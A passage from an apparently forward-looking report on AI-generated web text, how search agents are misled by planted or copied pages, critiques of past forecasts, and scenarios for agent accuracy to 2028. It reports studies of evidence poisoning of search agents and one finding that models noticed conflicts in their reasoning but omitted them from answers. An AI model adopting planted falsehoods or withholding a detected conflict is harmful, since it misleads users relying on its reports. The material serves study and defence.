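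Instructions can change when the model stops. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page from 12% to 28%. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64–67%. The researchers wrote these more specific instructions with the trap in mind, so the results show what the right advice can achieve rather than what a developer could expect on the open web.

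Search agents sometimes don't open the right page even when it appears in their search results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave agents a wrong hint. Qwen3.5 gave the hinted answer in ten runs. The right page appeared in its search results in eight of those runs, but the model opened it in only three.

The agent also has to check that the record answers the question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes agents that find true evidence about a closely related question and use it to answer the user's question. A genuine recall notice for the company's K1 kettle could mislead an agent in this way. Telling agents to check each detail of the question reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them.

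Reading originals takes more time and money than reading summaries, and some originals are behind a login or were never online.

### Tracing copies to their source

Pages that copy one another don't corroborate each other, so an agent should count separate origins instead of pages. It can look for links and credits, compare publication dates, and notice when pages share an unusual phrase or mistake. Four of the kettle pages appeared after the local report, use its wording and don't mention the notice, so the five pages count as one source.

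Real assistants often fail to notice when sources aren't independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automated check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the apparently separate sources cited for a main claim weren't independent. Because the answers were selected for being correct, this doesn't show how often copied sources lead to wrong ones.

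Repetition alone can sway a model. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models the same information twice from the same social media user, and all of them preferred it to a government source that contradicted it. When the information appeared only once but was attributed to two social media users, the models mostly still preferred the government source, so the repeated text influenced them more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition only partly reduced the effect. Combining such an instruction with extra training reduced it by up to 79% in one small model.

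Newer models can do better when the text makes the origins of reports clear. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared two reports based on one observation with two based on separate observations. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, but it shifted GPT-6 Sol's by less than one point when the evidence was arranged differently. Web pages seldom state their origins so clearly, and planted pages may hide them.

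*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on product recommendations and found that they were worse at recognising false evidence when it came with apparent support, such as ratings and certificates.

Checking every answer for copied sources needn't take much computation. In the study of Yuanbao answers, a small model trained for this task judged sourcing correctly in 83.9% of test cases. The best larger model tested reached 86.6% but generated over six times as much text per judgment. The researchers then used the small model to train another model to write better-sourced answers, and the share of answers that had independent sources and didn't overlook a conflict rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. This share doesn't measure whether the answers are true, because two independent sources can both be wrong.

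### Resolving contradictions

If the agent opens the company's notice, it has one page with 2024 and five with 2025. A majority vote gives the wrong answer. The agent has to recognise that the company decides which kettles it recalls and the other pages only report its decision.

Models vary widely in how they use such information. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models short texts in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. With no other evidence, the better source would be right 87.5% of the time, so it makes sense to follow it. The researchers then swapped the two track records to see whether the models changed sides. In the table, a score of 100 means the model always followed the better record, and 0 means the swap made no difference.

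| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

All six models could say which source had the better record, but some hardly used that knowledge. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, while the Qwen models didn't improve. GPT-6 Sol also took account of when events happened and ignored the order in which the text presented them, which would help with a question like which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Both timing and order strongly influenced Qwen3.5-27B. These tests didn't involve searching, so they don't show that GPT-6 Sol would handle the kettle question well.

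Instructions can make a model use information it already has. Restating the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4.

Too much scepticism can make agents less accurate when search results are correct, though. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew. The models adopted false answers less often (67.6% of the time, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if the models replaced every false answer they avoided with a correct one, this instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of searches returned misleading results. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with more searches reduced the adoption of false answers less, to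 70.0%, but didn't lower accuracy with correct results.

### Does more searching help?

More searching helps if it finds better evidence and the agent uses it. Searching again for news about the kettle may just find more copies of the local report, while checking the regulator's register could settle the question.

Bi and colleagues found that agents that searched in several steps were better at avoiding fake products than models that received all their pages at once, but weren't consistently better at recognising false evidence. Advising the agents to be cautious made them check more, but once they had accepted a fake product, checking seldom led them to drop it.

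In Zhu and colleagues' tests, agents adopted a false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw it just before writing the report. Doing research after seeing the conclusion apparently gives an agent a chance to find better evidence.

Having a second agent check the finished report can also help, but that agent may find the same false pages again. With no defence, one of the agents adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of its reports, depending on the model. Telling it to verify evidence from the start reduced this to 37–57%, and the final check reduced it to 20–58%. With one model, the rate was 62% when both defences were used, higher than with either alone.

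Agents also don't necessarily search more when pages conflict. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 averaged 6.5 tool calls without the false article and 6.6 with it. In one case it made 162 calls and still put a series of events in the wrong order.

### Declining to answer

If the evidence remains weak, the agent can report that instead of answering. Suppose a right answer earns one point, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. The agent should answer only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9.

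This works only if the agent can realistically estimate its chance of being right. Shah and Ozgur found that models stayed highly confident even when the false article had misled them. Models also rarely decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option when two sources conflicted and nothing in the text favoured either. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%.

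Sometimes a problem appears in a model's reasoning but not in its response to the user. When models in Yang and colleagues' tests adopted false answers from altered search results or calculations, only 4.2% of their responses included a warning. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted false answers from altered search results, 63% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding responses did.

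A careful agent that finds the kettle company's notice would tell the owner that the recall covers her kettle, link to the notice, and mention that several sites give the wrong year. If it can't find the notice, it should say that the only evidence is one local report that other sites have copied. It should also advise her not to use the kettle until the company confirms which kettles it has recalled, since wrongly telling her it is safe would do her much more harm than a few days without it.

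## What should we expect by the end of 2028?

We estimate that 30 to 46% of web pages will contain AI text at the end of 2028, up from about 24% in August 2026. Agents will probably answer more questions correctly, but they will still be much more likely to get obscure questions wrong than well-covered ones. These estimates need wide margins of error because two famous forecasts about AI and the web for 2026 both look wrong.

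### The forecast that 90% of online content would be synthetic

According to Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, experts estimated that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol had held workshops with more than 80 law enforcement experts, but its footnote for this figure cites only consultant Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes*.

Schick gave two other versions of the forecast in 2021, one in an interview by Schaefer (2021), *The hope and peril of synthetic content*, and the other in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*.

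| Version | Kind of content | AI's share | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick to Schaefer, February 2021 | All content people engage with | All of it, wholly or partly | Increasingly evident within five to seven years |
| Schick to Wiblin and Harris, April 2021 | Audiovisual content online | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| Europol, 2022 | Online content | As much as 90% | 2026 |

Europol's version of the forecast covers more kinds of content than the April 2021 podcast version, and its target date is about four years earlier. In the podcast, Schick attributed the figure to experts she didn't name and called it "a really punchy stat".

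Schick also advises Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Truepic, which makes tools for authenticating media, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. Riparbelli, Synthesia's chief executive, has made a similar forecast. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (2025), he recalls predicting in about 2020 that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025, and he still expects to "get close to that in the coming years". Both companies benefit if people expect a lot of synthetic media, though that doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

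The 90% forecast was far too high for text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, and Graphite classified about 50% of new English articles as mostly AI. For all pages, a 2022 prediction of no AI text would have been off by 24 points, compared with 66 for the 90% forecast. The 90% forecast was slightly better for new articles, where it was off by 40 points instead of 50.

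The wording also makes the forecast hard to score, since "as much as 90%" is compatible with any lower figure. None of these surveys covers pictures, audio or video, so they don't test Schick's forecast about audiovisual content, which runs until 2030. People still repeat the number, sometimes inaccurately. For example, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gives Europol's figure as 92%.

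### The forecast that search volume would fall by a quarter

In February 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25% by 2026 as people turned to AI chatbots. But *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, according to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Google's queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years.

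That count may include AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. According to Forrester's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026), AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue. Gartner didn't define "traditional" in its announcement. If AI Mode doesn't count as traditional, the rest of Google's search could have grown more slowly than the total, or shrunk.

Outside data are mixed. The research firms Datos and SparkToro found that traditional search made up about 10% of US desktop activity at the end of 2025, the same as a year earlier (Tubefilter's *AI isn’t just changing where we search. It’s changing how we search* (2026)). But the same firms also provide the strongest support for Gartner's forecast. They found that Google searches per US desktop user fell by nearly 20% in a year, most likely because of AI answers and other instant results (MarTech's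 *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%*).

The average Google desktop user made 103 searches in October 2025, 15% fewer than the 120.74 of a year earlier. Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* instead attributes the higher 2024 figure to that year's US election and treats about 100 searches a month as normal. These per-user desktop figures don't measure total searches, which also depend on phone searches and the number of users.

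One widely reported test of Gartner's forecast does not confirm it. The marketing agency Fractl examined about a million popular search terms, and PPC Land wrongly reports that search volume fell 29%. That figure is the share of searches that used terms in decline. Those terms accounted for 10.29 billion of 35.4 billion monthly searches, while terms on the rise accounted for 10.31 billion.

If the near-equal totals are the terms' total search volumes, as PPC Land's description suggests, Fractl's conclusion that overall demand was flat doesn't follow from them either, because the change in demand depends on how much each group changed. If the declining terms lost a tenth of their searches and the rising ones gained a fifth, the total would have grown by about a billion a month.

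Fractl's survey of 1,004 US consumers is more informative. It found that 70% were using AI tools more than they had a year earlier, but only 17% were using traditional search less. Gartner's own research is consistent with this. Only about a third of the 377 US consumers it surveyed thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning new information, and Gartner (2026) called AI tools "far from replacing traditional channels".

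Total search volume has therefore very probably not fallen by 25%. Gartner was closer on the effect on websites, which do lose visitors to AI answers, and it correctly predicted more emphasis on watermarks. Gartner (2025) also forecast that by 2026 people would create over a third of web content for AI-powered search. That may be impossible to check, because readers can seldom tell why somebody made a page.

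### How the stock can rise while the flow stays flat

A forecast of the AI share of the web has to reconcile two trends. The AI share of new English articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the AI share of all pages has risen by 8.1 points a year. A simple model shows how both can be true:

next year's AI share = (1 − *r*) × this year's AI share + *r* × AI share of new pages,

where *r* is the fraction of pages that are new or rewritten each year.

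Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, 31% of pages are replaced each year, and half of the new pages contain AI text. In the first year, about 74 of the 310 pages that disappear contain AI text, compared with 155 of their replacements. The number of pages with AI text rises to 321, so their share goes up by 8.1 percentage points even though the rate among new pages stays at 50%. In the second year, the share goes up by only 5.6 points because more of the pages that disappear contain AI text.

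A renewal rate of 31% matches the recent growth only if the stock is still growing by 8.1 percentage points a year at today's level. If growth has already begun to slow, a lower rate fits better. A rate of 22% takes the stock from about 11% in January 2025 to 24% by August 2026. The table starts from that 24% and also includes a middle rate of 27%.

| Assumption | AI share of pages, end of 2027 | End of 2028 |
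|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 8.1 points a year | 35% | 43% |
| Flow stays at 50%, 22% of pages renewed a year | 32% | 36% |
| Flow stays at 50%, 27% renewed | 33% | 38% |
| Flow stays at 50%, 31% renewed | 34% | 39% |
| Flow stays at 40%, 31% renewed | 30% | 33% |
| Flow jumps to 100%, 27% renewed | 51% | 64% |

The last row is a check on forecasts like Riparbelli's. Even if every new page contained AI text from now on, old pages would keep the share of all pages with AI text far below 90% at the end of 2028. This applies only to written pages, since video may turn over much faster.

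### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't fully explain why growth sped up. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, so it averaged roughly 35% between February 2023 and January 2025. At that share, a renewal rate of about 15% reproduces the period's growth of 4.6 points a year. Reproducing the later, faster growth requires a renewal rate of about 22%.

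If the renewal rate had stayed at 15%, about 68% of new pages since January 2025 would have to contain AI text, which is well above Graphite's figure for articles. The difference could be due to faster publishing, which He and Govindan found on sites that switched to AI text, or to a change in detector accuracy.

The two trends also cover different pages, since Graphite counts English articles while Visokay and colleagues count pages of all kinds in all languages. Of the pages in the second group, 37% contain no English, and AI text is less common on those, so the AI share of all new pages may well be below 50%. Assuming that 40% of new pages are AI-generated and 31% of pages are renewed fits the rise since January 2025 just as well, but gives an overall AI share of only 33% at the end of 2028.

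English pages will provide an earlier test. Their AI share was 32.8% in August 2026 and had been growing by 10.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 50% in March 2028. Under the model, if the AI share of new English pages stays at 50%, the share of all English pages would be only about 44% at the end of 2028.

The renewal rate also depends on Common Crawl, because a page counts as new to the archive when the crawler first visits it. The crawls that Visokay and colleagues used range from 1.11 billion to 2.06 billion pages with enough text. If the crawler started visiting newer pages, the measured AI share would rise even if the web stayed the same.

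Pew Research Center's survey implies much slower renewal. Its figures suggest that about a quarter of English pages were created after ChatGPT's release, so only about 8% are renewed each year. With Pew's 10% AI share as the starting point and an assumed 50% share among new pages, the model gives 14% at the end of 2027 and 17% at the end of 2028. Forecasters therefore need to say which survey their AI share refers to.

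The largest risk to any of these forecasts is that detectors miss text from newer models. Suppose the flow stays at 50%, but detectors catch only 60% as much new AI text as researchers assume when they correct for errors. The measured flow would then be 30%. If 27% of pages are renewed each year, the measured stock would be only 27% at the end of 2028, when the true stock would be 38%.

There is an 80% chance that the true share of pages with AI text will be between 30 and 46%, for pages like those that Visokay and colleagues sampled. The best single guess is 38%. The range extends above the straight line's 43% because models could come to write far more of the shop listings and business pages that Graphite doesn't count.

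### Three scenarios for agents

How often agents give wrong answers depends less on how much of the web is AI-generated than on whether people keep publishing original facts where agents can read them, whether search engines rank those pages above copies, and how carefully agents check what they read. The scenarios below combine these factors differently. Their probabilities are also this report's estimates, and a mixed outcome counts toward the scenario it most resembles.

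In the careful agents scenario (35%), better checking makes up for most of the web's problems. Agents routinely open original records, treat copied pages as one source, and tell users when the evidence is weak. Search engines get better at finding the original of a reworded story, and payments from AI companies keep most important sources open. One sign of this would be that fewer than 40% of reputable news sites disallow ChatGPT's page reader, down from 45% in May 2025, because publishers have agreed terms.

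An uneven web is more likely (50%). In this scenario, large newspapers, governments and scientific publishers continue to supply facts, but local and specialist sources shrink or restrict access. Search engines treat AI text roughly as they do now. Agents check thoroughly when a user pays for it or the stakes are obvious, and otherwise use the first few results. This scenario would become more likely if big publishers signed licensing deals while small ones kept closing.

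A hollow web (15%) combines failures in all three areas. Original sources close or block agents in large numbers, copied and planted pages crowd search results, and AI companies do minimal checking to save money. One warning sign would be more than 60% of reputable news sites disallowing ChatGPT's page reader. Another would be AI-dominant sites becoming more common in search results than among new sites, which would suggest that ranking favours them.

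Careful agents are more likely than a hollow web mainly because checking can improve quickly. GPT-6 Sol, for example, weighed sources' track records far better than GPT-5.4 did. An AI company can give millions of users a better agent with one software update, whereas a newspaper that has dismissed its reporters can't replace them so easily. An uneven web is still the most likely outcome, because careful checking costs money on every question and two years is a short time to fix the funding of local news.

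### What agents will cite and how often they will be right

The forecasts below are for December 2028 and cover the default versions of the leading AI search tools. A well-covered question has at least ten good pages from separate sources. A data void here has only one or two good pages and at least one other page that gives a wrong answer, as in the kettle recall example. If a scenario comes true, each of its ranges has an 80% chance of containing the actual figure. The last column weights the midpoint of each range by the scenario's probability.

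| | Careful agents | Uneven web | Hollow web | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 35% | 50% | 15% | |
| AI share of cited pages | 12–25% | 20–35% | 30–50% | 26% |
| Correct answers, well-covered questions | 97–99% | 95–98% | 88–95% | 96% |
| Correct answers, data voids | 75–90% | 60–80% | 35–60% | 71% |

These ranges imply about a one-in-five chance that accuracy will be below 95% on well-covered questions, and the same chance that it will be below 60% on data voids. The table covers only whether the answer is right. Fewer answers will also have a citation that fully supports them.

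The forecast for cited pages starts from a 2026 audit that flagged 16% of the pages cited by four AI search tools as AI text. If that share rises in proportion to the AI share of all pages, it will be about 25% when 38% of all pages are AI text. It would be lower if the tools got better at selecting original sources, and probably higher if they ran more searches on obscure subjects. Repeating the audit with the same 712 questions and an up-to-date detector would be the most useful check. A result above 30% by the end of 2027 would raise the forecast, and one below 16% would lower it.

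Accuracy is already high on well-covered questions. In one set of tests, six models answered 94% of ordinary factual questions correctly when their search results were correct, and newer models should make fewer mistakes of their own. More AI text makes little difference to accuracy on these questions as long as the pages are independent. For example, if AI pages are wrong 20% of the time and other pages 10%, raising the AI share of the pages an agent reads from 16% to 26% raises the share of wrong pages from 11.6% to 12.6%. An agent that takes the majority answer from three independent pages would then be wrong 4.4% of the time, up from 3.7%.

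A new round of the European broadcasters' audit would test this forecast, although questions about the news are harder than average. If more than 15% of current tools' answers still had significant accuracy problems, compared with 20% in 2025, the forecast of 96% would be too high. If fewer than 5% did, it would look too low.

Accuracy in data voids is harder to forecast because today's level is uncertain. In tests, several newer models repeated planted false answers about half the time. But in a real data void the good page sometimes ranks first, so 50 to 60% is a reasonable guess for today's accuracy. The forecast of 71% assumes that better checking outweighs the loss of some original sources. It would be too high if those sources disappeared faster than agents learned to recognise that they were missing.

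The observation that would change this forecast most is a test of whether ordinary agents, without special instructions, can resist a single false page. GPT-5.4 kept only 19% of its accuracy in one such benchmark. Suppose a leading agent keeps at least 75% by the end of 2027. That result might have an 80% chance of happening if agents are becoming careful, 30% on the way to an uneven web, and 5% on the way to a hollow one. Bayes' rule, which multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of the observation and rescales the results to add up to 100%, then gives:

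| Scenario | Probability now | If a leading agent passes the test | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agents | 35% | 64% | 12% |
| Uneven web | 50% | 34% | 62% |
| Hollow web | 15% | 2% | 25% |
| Expected accuracy on data voids | 71% | 78% | 66% |
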